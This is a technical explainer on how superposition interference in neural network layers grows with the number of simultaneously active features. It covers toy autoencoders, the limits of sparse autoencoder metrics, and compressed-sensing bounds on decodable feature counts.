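# Superposition interference as the number of simultaneously active features rises

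## Active features, interference and what a dictionary counts

Superposition interference is an error in reading a neural network's internal state. It occurs when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap, and several of those features are active on the same input. A few active features interfere with one another only slightly, but the interference adds up as more become active, until a reader can no longer tell from the activation which features were present.

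A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each token every layer holds a vector of numbers, its activation *h*. The usual account of what *h* contains is additive. A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", that the layer by assumption represents as a direction wᵢ, scaled by the property's strength fᵢ. The activation is then the sum

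h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₘwₘ,

or h = Wf for short, where the matrix W has the feature directions as its columns. Three numbers describe the situation. The width *d* is the number of dimensions of the layer, the feature count *m* is the number of features it can represent at all, and the active count *k* is the number of features whose strength is non-zero on this one input.

Networks are highly nonlinear, so it is not obvious that activations should add up in this way. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested this on a vision model in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They added the model's activation for a picture of an elephant to its activation for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to its activation for a picture of both. Across ten such examples, the effect was statistically clear in the model's activations and absent in the raw pixels. The additive model is still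 an approximation. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) include a residual term for whatever the sum leaves out. They also point to properties such as the day of the week, which some language models appear to lay out on a circle that no single direction can capture.

A space of *d* dimensions has at most *d* directions at right angles to one another, so a network that represents *m* features, with *m* greater than *d*, must use overlapping directions for some of them. This is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can learn it in training. When every feature was active on nearly every input, a network with five features and two dimensions represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active and equally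 important, it represented all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

The price shows up when someone reads a feature back. The simplest method is a linear readout, which takes the inner product of *h* with the feature's own direction. For directions of length one it gives

⟨wᵢ, h⟩ = fᵢ + Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ fⱼ, with the sum running over all j ≠ i.

The first term is the desired strength. The rest is interference, and only active features contribute to it, because every other fⱼ is zero. Interference can also help. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of the words occurring in passages of Wikipedia text. They found related words arranged so that "December" added to the reading for "Christmas", which helped because the two words tend to occur together. Interference does harm when overlaps don't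 match such patterns in the data, or when an input breaks those patterns.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Elhage and colleagues introduced it, and Shi and colleagues work it out in full. The first feature has direction +1 and the second has direction −1, so h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability *p* and off (0) otherwise.

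The decoder reads the features back with a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. It estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). If only the first feature is on, h = 1 and the decoder correctly returns (1, 0). If only the second is on, h = −1 and it correctly returns (0, 1). If both are on, h = 0, the same as when neither is on, so the decoder returns (0, 0) and misses both. Features of unequal strength cancel only partially. Strengths of 0.9 and 0.4, for example, give h = 0.5, so the decoder underestimates the first feature and misses the second.

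The ReLU decoder errs by 1 on each feature with probability p², and each feature has variance p(1 − p), so the unexplained share of the variance is p/(1 − p). The decoder explains about 89% of each feature's variance at p = 0.1 and about 99% at p = 0.01, and the explained share approaches 100% as p approaches 0.

The best linear decoder stays at 50% however rare the features are. Half the variance of *h* comes from the other feature, and a linear map cannot remove it. The best estimate of f₁ rises by a half when the first feature turns on and falls by a half when the second does. So a poor score from a linear probe (a linear readout fitted to labelled examples) does not show that the layer lacks a feature.

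Storing both features in the shared dimension also produces a lower expected squared error than assigning the dimension to one of them and always reading the other as zero. The error is 2p² with sharing and *p* without it. At p = 0.01, sharing has one fiftieth of the error.

### Rare on average, active together

Those averages don't show that the decoder fails completely when both features are active (k = 2). At p = 0.01, both are active in only one input out of 10,000, so explained variance can be 99% even though the decoder loses both features on every such input.

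Elhage and colleagues split the training loss of their toy networks by the number of active features, with one term for inputs with none, one for inputs with exactly one, and so on up to all *m*. Each term is weighted by how often such inputs occur. When features are rare, the terms for zero and one active feature dominate, so reducing the others does little to lower the total loss. The definition of superposition that Prieto and colleagues propose also depends on how often inputs occur. It requires the directions to overlap and a single decoder to explain nearly all of each feature's variance. Because that variance is averaged over the whole distribution of inputs, a set of features can meet the definition even if the decoder recovers them poorly on particular inputs.

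An example from Shi and colleagues shows how recovery gets worse as more features become active. Three features lie in a plane at 120° to one another, so each pair of directions has inner product −½, and a ReLU decoder reads them. The decoder recovers a single active feature exactly, at any strength. With two features active at strength 1, it identifies the right pair but reads each as ½. With all three active at that strength, the directions sum to zero, so the activation is identical to that of an empty input and no decoder can tell the two apart.

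Even in very regular data, *k* on a given token can differ from average sparsity, the mean number of active features over a dataset. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations from 3,200 features, each active independently with probability 0.00625. The mean is 20 active features per sample and the standard deviation is about 4.5, so most samples have between 11 and 29. Features of real text tend to occur together, which widens that spread.

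### What a dictionary counts

In a trained language model nobody knows the feature directions in advance, so researchers estimate them. The main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on a large sample of activations from one place in the model. It works in two steps:

z = σ(Uh + b), then ĥ = Dz + c.

The first step, the encoder, turns the activation into a long list *z* of latents, and the function σ (a ReLU or a stricter threshold) leaves only a few of them non-zero. The second step rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the columns of *D*, which form the dictionary, plus an offset. Training makes ĥ close to *h* while keeping the number of non-zero latents low. In the theory of superposition, "decoder" refers to whatever reads the features off *h*, which in an SAE is the encoder.

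A transcoder has the same two steps, but it takes the input of one of the model's sublayers, usually the feed-forward block, and predicts that sublayer's output. Its error therefore combines errors in reading the input with errors in approximating the sublayer's computation.

Whoever trains the dictionary chooses its length, so the length is not evidence about *m*. A latent may match a feature of the model, part of one, or a blend of several. Three similar-looking counts therefore need to be distinguished.

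The number of active features, *k*, is a property of the model and the token, and nobody can observe it directly on real text. The per-token L0 is the number of latents that are non-zero at that token. The sparsity budget *K* is the number of latents that the dictionary's design or training lets it use. A TopK SAE keeps the *K* largest latents at each token and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is at or very near *K* whatever the token contains. A BatchTopK SAE applies the budget to a whole batch of tokens, which fixes the average L0 but lets it vary from token to token. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent, and a penalty during training steers the average L0 towards a target.

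The number of active features (k), the SAE's average budget (K) and the number of latents it switches on for a given sample can all differ, so the last two don't reveal the first. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built an artificial benchmark with 16,384 known features, of which 34 are active on average, and trained SAEs on it with average budgets between 15 and 45. As an invented example, suppose one sample has k = 41, and a BatchTopK SAE with K = 25 switches on 30 latents for it, 27 of which correspond to active features. The other three latents are false positives, and the SAE has missed 14 active features. Its precision is 27/30, or 90%, and its recall is 27/41, or about 66%.

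Even a generous budget would not make L0 equal to *k*. One latent that represents two properties occurring together incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two separate latents, which encourages merging and pushes L0 below *k*. L0 can also be too high because several latents represent the same direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on ten language models and found that the single direction with the most variance was typically reconstructed by many partly aligned latents, between 38 and 106 in each dictionary. When several of these fire together, L0 counts that direction more than once.

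### Reconstruction and support recovery

Four measures of error are in common use, and each has its own blind spot.

| Measure | How to compute it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | ‖h − ĥ‖² at one token | It grows with the size of the activation, so tokens are hard to compare |
| Normalised error | ‖h − ĥ‖² / ‖h‖² | One very large component can swamp all the others |
| Explained variance | 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the total variance of *h* | It is an average over tokens and says nothing about any one of them |
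| Rise in loss | The model's next-token prediction loss with ĥ in place of *h*, minus its ordinary loss | It does not show which part of the activation caused the damage |

The second blind spot is large in practice. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extreme values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. As a result, a single direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. The same can happen with a single token. Suppose an activation has squared size 100, of which 99 lies along one direction that the SAE reproduces perfectly. A squared error of 0.5 is then a normalised error of only 0.5%, even though the SAE has missed half of the remaining squared size. A token with a massive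 activation will therefore score well almost regardless of how well the SAE reconstructs its other features.

Explained variance and the rise in loss can also diverge. Shi and colleagues describe an ordinary SAE with 593 latents near one high-variance direction, while an SAE trained partly on the model's output had two. At tokens after the first, disrupting that direction hardly changed the model's predictions.

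All four measures assess reconstruction. They do not measure support recovery, which is whether a dictionary identifies the active features, regardless of their strengths. In the one-dimensional example, h = 0 when both features are on, so an SAE with exactly the right two directions reconstructs h with zero error by activating neither direction, and misses both features. In general, once *m* exceeds *d*, the directions are linearly dependent, so different combinations of features can produce the same activation, and a small error does not show which combination is active.

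Trained dictionaries can explain much of the variance while recovering few of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of SAE on artificial data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and set its L0 to the true average of 20. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (Matryoshka SAEs must also reconstruct from nested parts of their dictionary) explained about 67% of the variance, but the BatchTopK dictionary had a close match for only 3 of the 3,200 feature directions. TopK, by contrast, found 99.9% of them. When some features were far more common than others, as is likely in language, all four types explained 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the directions and the other three found between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

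Support recovery requires finding the feature directions and identifying which features are active in each sample. The TopK dictionary that found almost every direction could activate only 20 latents at a time, so on a sample with 27 active features it had to leave out at least seven.

The true features behind real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues checked SAEs indirectly. On language-model activations, SAEs with some of their parts held at or near random values reached an explained variance of 0.79, against 0.85 for fully trained ones. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary's directions are right. This does not make trained dictionaries worthless, since the remaining parts of the partly random SAEs still learned.

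The strengths of SAE latents can also mislead. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that SAEs shrink the features whose directions overlap most with others, sometimes to zero. In one of its examples, a feature with a true strength of 0.5 ranks above the strongest feature, which has a true strength of 1.0, so someone who looked only at the top latent would name the wrong feature.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured support directly by treating each latent as a detector for the known feature it matches best. They scored the detectors with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best SAEs peaked at about 0.88, while supervised probes trained on the same activations averaged 0.97, so the activations contained most of the information the SAEs missed. Raising L0 improved recall and lowered precision. The matching pursuit SAE, which picks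 its latents one at a time and subtracts each contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but was among the poor performers at detection. They then varied the activation width from 1,536 down to 256 dimensions, which forces the same features to overlap more, while holding the L0 of every SAE at 25. Explained variance fell for the other SAE types but rose for matching pursuit, even as its F1 score dropped, because the extra overlap gave it more ways to rebuild the activation from the wrong features.

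## Calculating how interference grows with the active count

The interference on feature *i* is the sum of fⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ over the other active features. Its size depends on how much the directions overlap and whether the overlaps reinforce or cancel. The simplest assumption is that the directions are independent random unit vectors.

If we take wᵢ as an axis, the overlap ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ is the component of wⱼ along that axis. The squares of the *d* components of a unit vector add up to 1, and a random vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so each squared component averages 1/*d*. Positive and negative overlaps are equally likely, so an overlap has mean 0 and variance 1/*d*.

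Now suppose that *k* features are active at strength 1, and someone reads a feature that is inactive. The reading is a sum of *k* independent overlaps, and the variances of independent terms add:

variance of the interference = k/d, so its typical size is √(k/d).

Because the terms partly cancel, quadrupling the number of active features only doubles the typical interference. An inactive feature receives interference from all k active features and an active one from the other k − 1, so the typical size is almost the same for both. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) distinguishes false positives, which are caused by interference on inactive features, from false negatives, which are caused by interference on active ones.

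Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, derive the exact distribution of readings for a very similar set of directions, whose components are random normal numbers and whose lengths are therefore only close to one. Readings of inactive features have mean 0 and variance k/d. Readings of active features have mean 1 and variance (k + 1)/d, slightly more than the (k − 1)/d for directions of length exactly one, because the lengths vary. The inactive readings on an input all scale with the length of *h*. If the active directions happen to add up to an unusually long *h*, false readings on that input grow together, so errors tend to cluster on a few inputs.

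Typical interference is not what decides whether a decoder can pick out the active features, because the decoder has to reject every inactive candidate, including the one with the worst luck. A normal variable exceeds *t* standard deviations with a probability of roughly e^(−t²/2). Among *m* candidates, about m·e^(−t²/2) will do so, and that number drops to one at t = √(2 ln m). This gives

largest false reading ≈ √(2k ln(m)/d).

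### A worked example

The following illustrative figures are calculated from these formulas, not from measurements of a model. They use a width of d = 2,304, as in Google's small language model Gemma-2-2b, and assume m = 65,536 features. Every active feature has strength 1, and the last two columns count a feature as active if its reading exceeds 0.5.

| Active features (k) | Typical interference | Largest false reading | Inactive features above 0.5 | Active features below 0.5 |
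|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.44 | almost always none | almost always none |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.98 | about 540 | about 1 |
| 400 | 0.42 | 1.96 | about 7,500 | about 46 |

With 20 active features, the true readings are clearly higher than the false ones. With 100, the typical interference is only a fifth of the signal, but the largest false reading is about as high as a true one. The rule finds 99 of the 100 active features, along with 540 false positives. A stricter cut-off of 0.87 would leave about one false positive but miss about 26 active features. With 400 active, the cut-off that leaves one false positive is about 1.74, and only about 15 of the 400 active features exceed it.

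The formula's value for the largest reading is slightly too high at realistic sizes. The largest of m = 65,536 normal variables averages about 8% less than √(2 ln m) standard deviations, which would lower the 0.98 to 0.90.

The feature count matters much less than the active count. Raising *m* from 65,536 to a billion raises the largest false reading by 37%, the same increase as raising *k* from 20 to about 37. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso similarly note that overlaps between pairs of features shrink with the square root of the width and depend only logarithmically on the number of features. They estimate that their benchmark, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, has about as much pairwise overlap as a billion features would have in roughly 2,000 dimensions.

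On average, training can't find directions that overlap much less than random ones. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total squared overlap of unit directions, which is 96.5% of the random value for the sizes in the table. Training can still determine which features overlap, and it can fit a decoder that filters out some of the interference.

### The toy autoencoder

Elhage and colleagues studied both choices in a network small enough to inspect completely. The input is a list *x* of *m* feature strengths, each of which is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to *d* numbers and rebuilds it:

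h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The network uses the same matrix to compress the features and to read them out. It rebuilds each feature by taking the feature's linear readout, adding a bias and applying the ReLU. Training minimises the average of Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)², where the weight Iᵢ is the importance of feature *i*.

Without the ReLU, the best network keeps the *d* most important features and drops the rest, however rare the features are, but with the ReLU, the solution depends on rarity. With 20 features and five dimensions, the ReLU network matched the linear one as long as the features were dense, then stored more of them in shared dimensions as they became rarer. The less important features shared dimensions first, initially in pairs pointing in opposite directions and later in other arrangements. The network with five features and two dimensions also has a stage between dropping three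 features and storing all five as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues show that when each feature is absent 80% of the time, this network stores the four most important as two opposite pairs and drops the fifth.

The split of the training loss by active count explains why. If each feature is active with probability *p*, the loss is

L = (1 − p)ᵐ L₀ + p(1 − p)ᵐ⁻¹ L₁ + p²(1 − p)ᵐ⁻² L₂ + … + pᵐ Lₘ.

Here L₂, for example, sums the loss over every possible pair of active features. L₀ only penalises positive biases, since an empty input should produce zeros. L₁ rewards the network for reproducing each feature when it is active alone and penalises the false readings that feature causes. The ReLU sets negative false readings to zero, so negative overlaps add nothing to L₁. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive false readings.

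In the pentagon network with p = 0.05, about 77% of inputs have no active feature, 20% have one, 2% have two and 0.1% have more. Training therefore produces an arrangement that works well when only one feature is active.

### What happens to an input with more active features

The pentagon shows how badly such an arrangement can fail. Suppose the bias and the lengths of the directions make the decoder exact when only one feature is active, at strength 1. If two neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, the decoder identifies the right pair but outputs 1.45 for each. If the two are not neighbours, their directions sum to a shorter vector along the direction of the feature between them. The decoder then outputs 0.45 for that inactive feature and 0 for both active ones. No decoder could distinguish this case from the middle feature being active alone at strength 0.62, because both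 produce the same activation. Half of all pairs in a pentagon are not neighbours, so at p = 0.05 this failure affects about 1% of inputs.

A network trained on inputs where features are rarely active together is poorly prepared for a crowded input, partly because such inputs contribute little to its loss and partly because the solution it learns for lone features can increase the error. A negative overlap causes no error while the affected feature is inactive, but it lowers the reading when that feature is active too. The bias removes false readings of the usual size, but an unusually large number of active features can produce interference too large for it to remove. A more negative bias would remove more interference but would also weaken true readings. The toy networks often limit interference by arranging features in small groups at right angles to one another, so that a feature receives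 interference only from its own group.

This argument needs care when applied to a large layer, because the terms for zero and one active feature dominate only if the average active count, m × p, is well below 1. In a layer with 65,536 features, of which 20 are active on average, almost no input has exactly one active feature, and training mostly deals with inputs that have about 20. It neglects inputs with far more. If features were independent, only about 5 inputs in 100,000 would have 40 or more active. Real features cluster, which makes such inputs more common and gives them more weight in training. How unprepared a real model is for them therefore depends on how often they appeared in its training data.

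### How the loss grows with the average active count

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of autoencoder at a larger scale, with 10,000 equally important features. With 50 features active on average, they found a sharp change at a critical width. Narrower networks represented some features and dropped the rest, although all the features were statistically identical, while wider networks represented every feature. The critical width grows roughly as k ln(m/k), where k here is the average active count.

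To explain the loss, they treat the interference as random noise whose variance is the product of the number of active represented features, their mean squared strength and the mean squared overlap. With many more features than dimensions and strengths of 1, this is k/d again. On each side of the critical width, the loss depends on the active count in a different way:

- Well below the critical width, most of the error comes from dropped features. Each costs its own squared strength whenever it is active, so the loss grows in proportion to *k*.
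- Well above the critical width, each of the *k* active features carries an error roughly proportional to k/d. The total therefore grows roughly as k²/d, with a logarithmic correction.

These formulas are approximations, not proven bounds, though the trained networks matched them well. Guo and colleagues trained a new network for each average active count, so their curves show how networks perform at the count they were trained on. A network trained at 20 active features and then given 100 could do worse than one trained at 100.

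Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, prove actual bounds, for a modified version of the network. It has no bias, all features are equally important, and positive and negative strengths are equally likely. An odd power, such as the cube, replaces the ReLU. They measure the gain, which is how far the loss falls below that of a network that always outputs zero. A linear network, or one that keeps its features at right angles, can achieve a gain of order p × d. With superposition and the power *q*, the best possible gain satisfies, up to constant factors,

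min(p·d^q, d·p^(1/q)) ≤ best gain ≤ min(p·d^q, d).

The result holds only if the width is large enough and there are more than d^q features. The upper limit of *d* also requires the strengths to have a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

The two bounds are tight only when features are rarely active together. They agree when *p* is below 1/d^q. The network can then store about d^q features instead of *d*, and its gain rises by the same factor. With *q* = 3 and *d* = 10, it can store about 1,000 features, each active on fewer than one input in 1,000, so on average fewer than one stored feature is active at a time.

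The bounds are further apart for more common features. At p = 0.008 in the same example, the best gain is between 2 and 8, ignoring constants. The lower figure comes from a network that stores only about 250 features, of which two are active on average, so the construction limits co-activation by storing fewer features. Numerical tests with 6,000 features in 10 and 15 dimensions did not establish where in this range the best gain lies. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner also doubt that ordinary training finds arrangements as structured as the one in their proof. Since the loss is an average over inputs, the bounds do not limit the error on any particular input with many active features.

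### Strong features and weak ones

The k/d formula assumes that all active features are equally strong. When strengths differ, the variance of the interference is the sum of the squared strengths divided by *d*, so one feature of strength 10 disturbs the others as much as 100 features of strength 1. In the layer from the worked example, with 20 features active at strength 1, raising one of them to strength 10 increases the typical interference from 0.09 to 0.23 and the largest false reading from 0.44 to 1.07. The other 19 features become as hard to identify as if more than 100 features of strength 1 were active.

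Weak features get lost even when no other feature dominates. With 20 features active at strength 1, an additional feature at strength 0.3 falls below the largest false reading of 0.44, so no cut-off can accept it and still reject every false reading. The LessWrong post *some costs of superposition* begins with features that are either on or off, then examines how far that assumption can be weakened. The calculation above suggests that intermediate values are among the first things a layer loses when many features are active.

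The active count therefore does not fully determine interference, and a token with few active features can still be hard to decode. Part of this difficulty comes from the linear readout. A decoder that first estimates the strong feature and subtracts its contribution can remove most of the interference that feature causes.

### Features that occur together

Random directions and independent features are the least realistic assumptions for real text. Prieto and colleagues dropped both by training the toy autoencoder on word lists from Wikipedia. Each list recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words, appeared in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs.

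Interference can improve a word's reconstruction. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band members, the network explained more than half of each word's variance in ordinary passages but almost none when the word appeared alone. In 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction by raising its reading. In similar passages without the word, the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false positive.

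The simplest case is a linear network whose feature strengths are so closely correlated that they span at most *d* dimensions. In the best such network, the interference on feature *i* is (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ, exactly the part of the feature's strength that its own direction is too short to reproduce. Real word counts only approximately meet this condition, so some harmful interference remains.

Constructive arrangements appeared mainly when the network was very narrow or when training penalised large weights. Such a penalty favours them because they need less total squared weight. A linear solution in 800 dimensions needs only 800, whereas giving each of 10,000 features its own direction of length one requires about 10,000. The two ways of handling interference also coexisted. In one 800-dimensional network, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to the chosen standard, while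 another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder.

Correlations between features can make an estimate of interference based on *k* too high or too low. On a typical passage, k/d can overstate the damage, because many of the overlaps help. But when related features overlap positively, their contributions add up instead of cancelling, so the total grows in proportion to *k* rather than its square root. If ten active features each overlap by 0.2 with a related feature that is absent, they produce a false reading of 2.0, compared with a typical 0.07 for random directions at a width of 2,304. When an unusual mixture of topics breaks the correlations seen in training, the overlaps remain but may no longer help. Prieto and colleagues used word lists, which are much simpler than a language model's activations, and they don't fully explain when the overlaps help more than they harm.

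### The training loss decides what counts as fitting

The number of features that fit in a layer also depends on which errors the loss penalises. The toy autoencoder's loss penalises every false reading on an inactive feature. If it scored only active features, a hundred features could share two dimensions, spaced evenly around a circle, without any ReLU. When one of them is active, its own direction gives the highest reading, so a decoder that picks the maximum identifies it correctly.

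That success depends on ignoring the other readings. Neighbouring directions on this circle are 3.6° apart, so when the active feature reads 1, each of its neighbours reads 0.998. A later layer that uses linear readouts would get high readings for dozens of features. Even the maximum rule usually fails when two features are active, because their sum points between them and some third feature gives the highest reading. The altered loss makes storage look almost unlimited because it leaves out the interference that makes inputs with many active features hard.

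Linda, a researcher writing on LessWrong, argues that squared error is an unusually bad loss for toy models of superposition. In her experiments, networks learned more small circuits than they had neurons, with only one or a few circuits in use at a time. Adding noise to the input made the networks spread each circuit over far fewer neurons. Since details of training can change how circuits are spread across neurons this much, the capacity of one toy model is weak evidence about the capacity of a language model, which is trained to predict text rather than to reconstruct its features.

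## Finding how many active features a layer can support

Mathematical results on sparse signals give limits on *k* that apply beyond any particular toy network. The limit depends on the decoder and on whether it must succeed on every input with *k* active features or only on a typical one. For the layer in the earlier worked example, with d = 2,304 and m = 65,536, the limit ranges from 3 active features to more than 1,000.

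The highest limit applies to any decoder. In 2,304 dimensions, any 2,305 directions are linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of them is zero. Moving half of the terms to the other side gives two different lists of features, neither with more than 1,153 active, that produce the same activation. No decoder can distinguish them, so none can succeed on every input once *k* exceeds d/2, which is 1,152 here. Below that number the activations can all be distinct, but a decoder might have to search through every combination of features, and a little noise could make two combinations indistinguishable.

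### Sparse optimisation and restricted isometry

A linear readout estimates each feature separately. A sparse-optimisation decoder looks for a whole list of strengths that explains the activation with few active features. The standard method, basis pursuit, avoids the search through combinations by minimising the sum of the absolute strengths:

minimise |f₁| + … + |fₘ| subject to Wf = h.

An invented example shows why this works. Three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and only the third is active, at strength 1. The linear readouts are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so the first two are false. Basis pursuit selects the combination of features that reproduces the activation with the smallest total strength. The third feature alone has a total of 1, the first two at strengths 0.6 and 0.8 have a total of 1.4, and every mixture of these two explanations also totals more than 1. Basis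 pursuit therefore correctly returns the third feature alone.

Basis pursuit can fail when two features are active. If the first is active at 0.6 and the second at 0.8, the activation is again (0.6, 0.8), and basis pursuit again returns the third feature.

Restricted isometry is the property that rules out such coincidences. A set of directions has it at order *s* if, for some constant *c* below 1,

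(1 − c)‖f‖² ≤ ‖Wf‖² ≤ (1 + c)‖f‖²

for every list *f* with at most *s* non-zero strengths. In plain terms, squeezing a sparse list into the layer's *d* dimensions hardly changes its length. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, explain why *k* active features require the property at order 2k. Two lists with *k* active features each differ in at most 2k places. If no such difference can shrink to zero, the two lists can't produce the same activation. In the example above, the list (0.6, 0.8, −1) shrinks to zero, so the property fails at order 3, and two active features would need order 4. Wide angles between directions don't guarantee the property. The three directions at 120° in the example from Shi and colleagues are as far apart as possible and still sum to zero.

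*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) starts from a classical theorem in compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct sparse signals from few measurements. If the feature directions satisfy a condition called restricted isometry, basis pursuit exactly recovers every list of *m* feature strengths with at most *k* non-zero entries. Random directions satisfy this condition with high probability at a width of order *k* log(*m*/*k*). Doubling the number of active features therefore requires slightly less than double the width.

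Restricted isometry also shows when a small reconstruction error is good evidence that a decoder has found the right features. Suppose the decoder uses the true directions and returns an estimate f̂ with L0 non-zero strengths. The reconstruction error is then W(f − f̂), and f − f̂ has at most k + L0 non-zero entries. If restricted isometry holds at order k + L0, the squared reconstruction error is within a factor of 1 ± c of the squared error in the strengths. If k + L0 exceeds the highest order at which it holds, a decoder can reconstruct the activation well from the wrong features.

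### One linear readout for every input

Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation, where a layer stores features as directions, from linear accessibility, where a linear readout can recover them. Researchers often merge the two. To study accessibility, they give each feature a storage direction wᵢ and a readout vector vᵢ, which may differ. They ask how wide a layer must be for every readout ⟨vᵢ, h⟩ to lie within ε of the true strength fᵢ, on every input with at most *k* active features and strengths between −1 and 1.

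Their upper bound comes from a simple construction. Give each feature a random direction whose entries are all ±1/√d, and read the feature with that same direction. If every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/k, then *k* active features can shift a reading by less than ε in total, even if they all push it the same way. The probability that some pair overlaps by more than a value μ is at most m²·e^(−dμ²/2). Setting μ = ε/k and allowing a failure probability of δ gives

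d ≥ (2k²/ε²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ)).

The width *d* grows with the square of *k* because the permitted overlap shrinks as 1/*k*, while overlaps between random directions shrink only as 1/√*d*.

Better directions would help only a little. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the largest overlap in any set of unit directions, which is about 0.02 for this layer. Requiring *k* such overlaps to sum to less than 0.5 therefore cannot certify more than 24 active features, however well training arranges the directions. This limits only what this method can prove, and separate readout vectors might still avoid this limit.

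Garg and colleagues show that the width *d* must be at least of order (k²/log k)·log(m/k), whatever the directions and readout vectors. Their proof uses the m × m matrix of responses ⟨vᵢ, wⱼ⟩. This matrix has rank at most *d*, and its diagonal entries are close to 1 because each feature must be read correctly when it is active alone.

1. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that a table with such a diagonal and very small entries everywhere else must have a high rank. If *d* is too small, some off-diagonal response therefore exceeds ε/k in size.
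2. The same argument applies to any subset of m/(4k + 1) features, so every subset of that size contains an interfering pair.
3. By Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, interfering pairs must then be so common that some readout responds this strongly to at least 2k other features.
4. At least *k* of those responses have the same sign. An input with exactly those *k* features active shifts the reading by more than ε, so the readout fails.

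The theorem requires ε to be larger than √5·*k*^1.5/√*m*. With *m* = 65,536 features and ε = 0.5, it applies for *k* up to 14. Garg and colleagues consider this restriction minor because they are mainly interested in *k* of order log *m* or smaller.

A ReLU SAE's encoder adds a bias and an activation function to each linear readout, but neither changes the order of the lower bound on width. Garg and colleagues show this for features that are either on or off, requiring only that each reading exceed a fixed threshold when its feature is on and not otherwise. An increasing activation function can't reverse the order of two readings, so it can't separate inputs that the linear readout fails to separate. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* concludes that standard SAEs are subject to the limits of linear decoding. This follows directly for ReLU encoders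 but is less certain for TopK encoders, because the theorem assumes one fixed threshold per feature and a TopK encoder's cut-off changes from input to input.

### A linear readout for a typical input

The nearly quadratic growth comes from worst-case inputs, on which the active features all push some reading in the same direction. *High-probability guarantees* sets such inputs aside by fixing the set of active features first and then drawing the feature directions at random, independently and uniformly. The interference on a reading then has a variance of at most k/d, and the probability that it exceeds ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/2k). Adding this probability over all *m* features and requiring the total to be no more than δ gives, without noise,

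d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

For a fixed error and failure probability, the width now grows as k log m. The strengths can follow any distribution as long as none exceeds 1 in size and they don't depend on the directions.

This result is consistent with the lower bound that covers every input. A set of features chosen without regard to the directions will very probably be read correctly, but other sets can fail. In a rough calculation for random directions at width 2,304, nearly every feature has some group of seven others whose overlaps with it add up to more than 0.5, so seven active features are enough to produce a false positive. But there are about 10³⁰ possible groups of seven, and the formula above implies that, on average, fewer than one in a trillion of them causes an error that large.

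The growth becomes quadratic again if the same formula has to cover every possible set of *k* features at once, because the permitted failure probability must then be divided among them. The logarithm of the number of sets is roughly k ln(m/k), which replaces ln(1/δ) and introduces a second factor of *k*.

### The limits for one layer

The table applies these results to d = 2,304 and m = 65,536. The linear readouts use ε = 0.5, half the strength of a fully active feature, and δ = 0.01.

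| Decoder | Where it must succeed | Condition | Largest *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear readout | Every input | (2k²/ε²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ)) ≤ d | 3 |
| Linear readout | A fixed set of active features, with 99% probability | (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ) ≤ d | 17 |
| Sparse optimisation | A typical input | 2k ln(m/k) ≤ d | about 200 |
| Any decoder, without noise | Every input | 2k ≤ d | 1,152 |

The largest overlap between feature directions limits the linear readout to 3 active features if it must work on every input. With 99% probability, none of the roughly two billion pairs of random directions overlaps by more than about 0.15. Three active features can then add at most 0.46 to a reading, but four could add 0.61.

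For a fixed set, 2/ε² is 8 and ln(2m/δ) is about 16.4, so each active feature requires about 131 dimensions. Dividing 2,304 by 131 gives a limit of 17.6 active features. This guarantee is conservative, so an input with 18 active features can still be readable. *High-probability guarantees* also gives a tighter estimate, based on the normal distribution, which raises the limit to 20.

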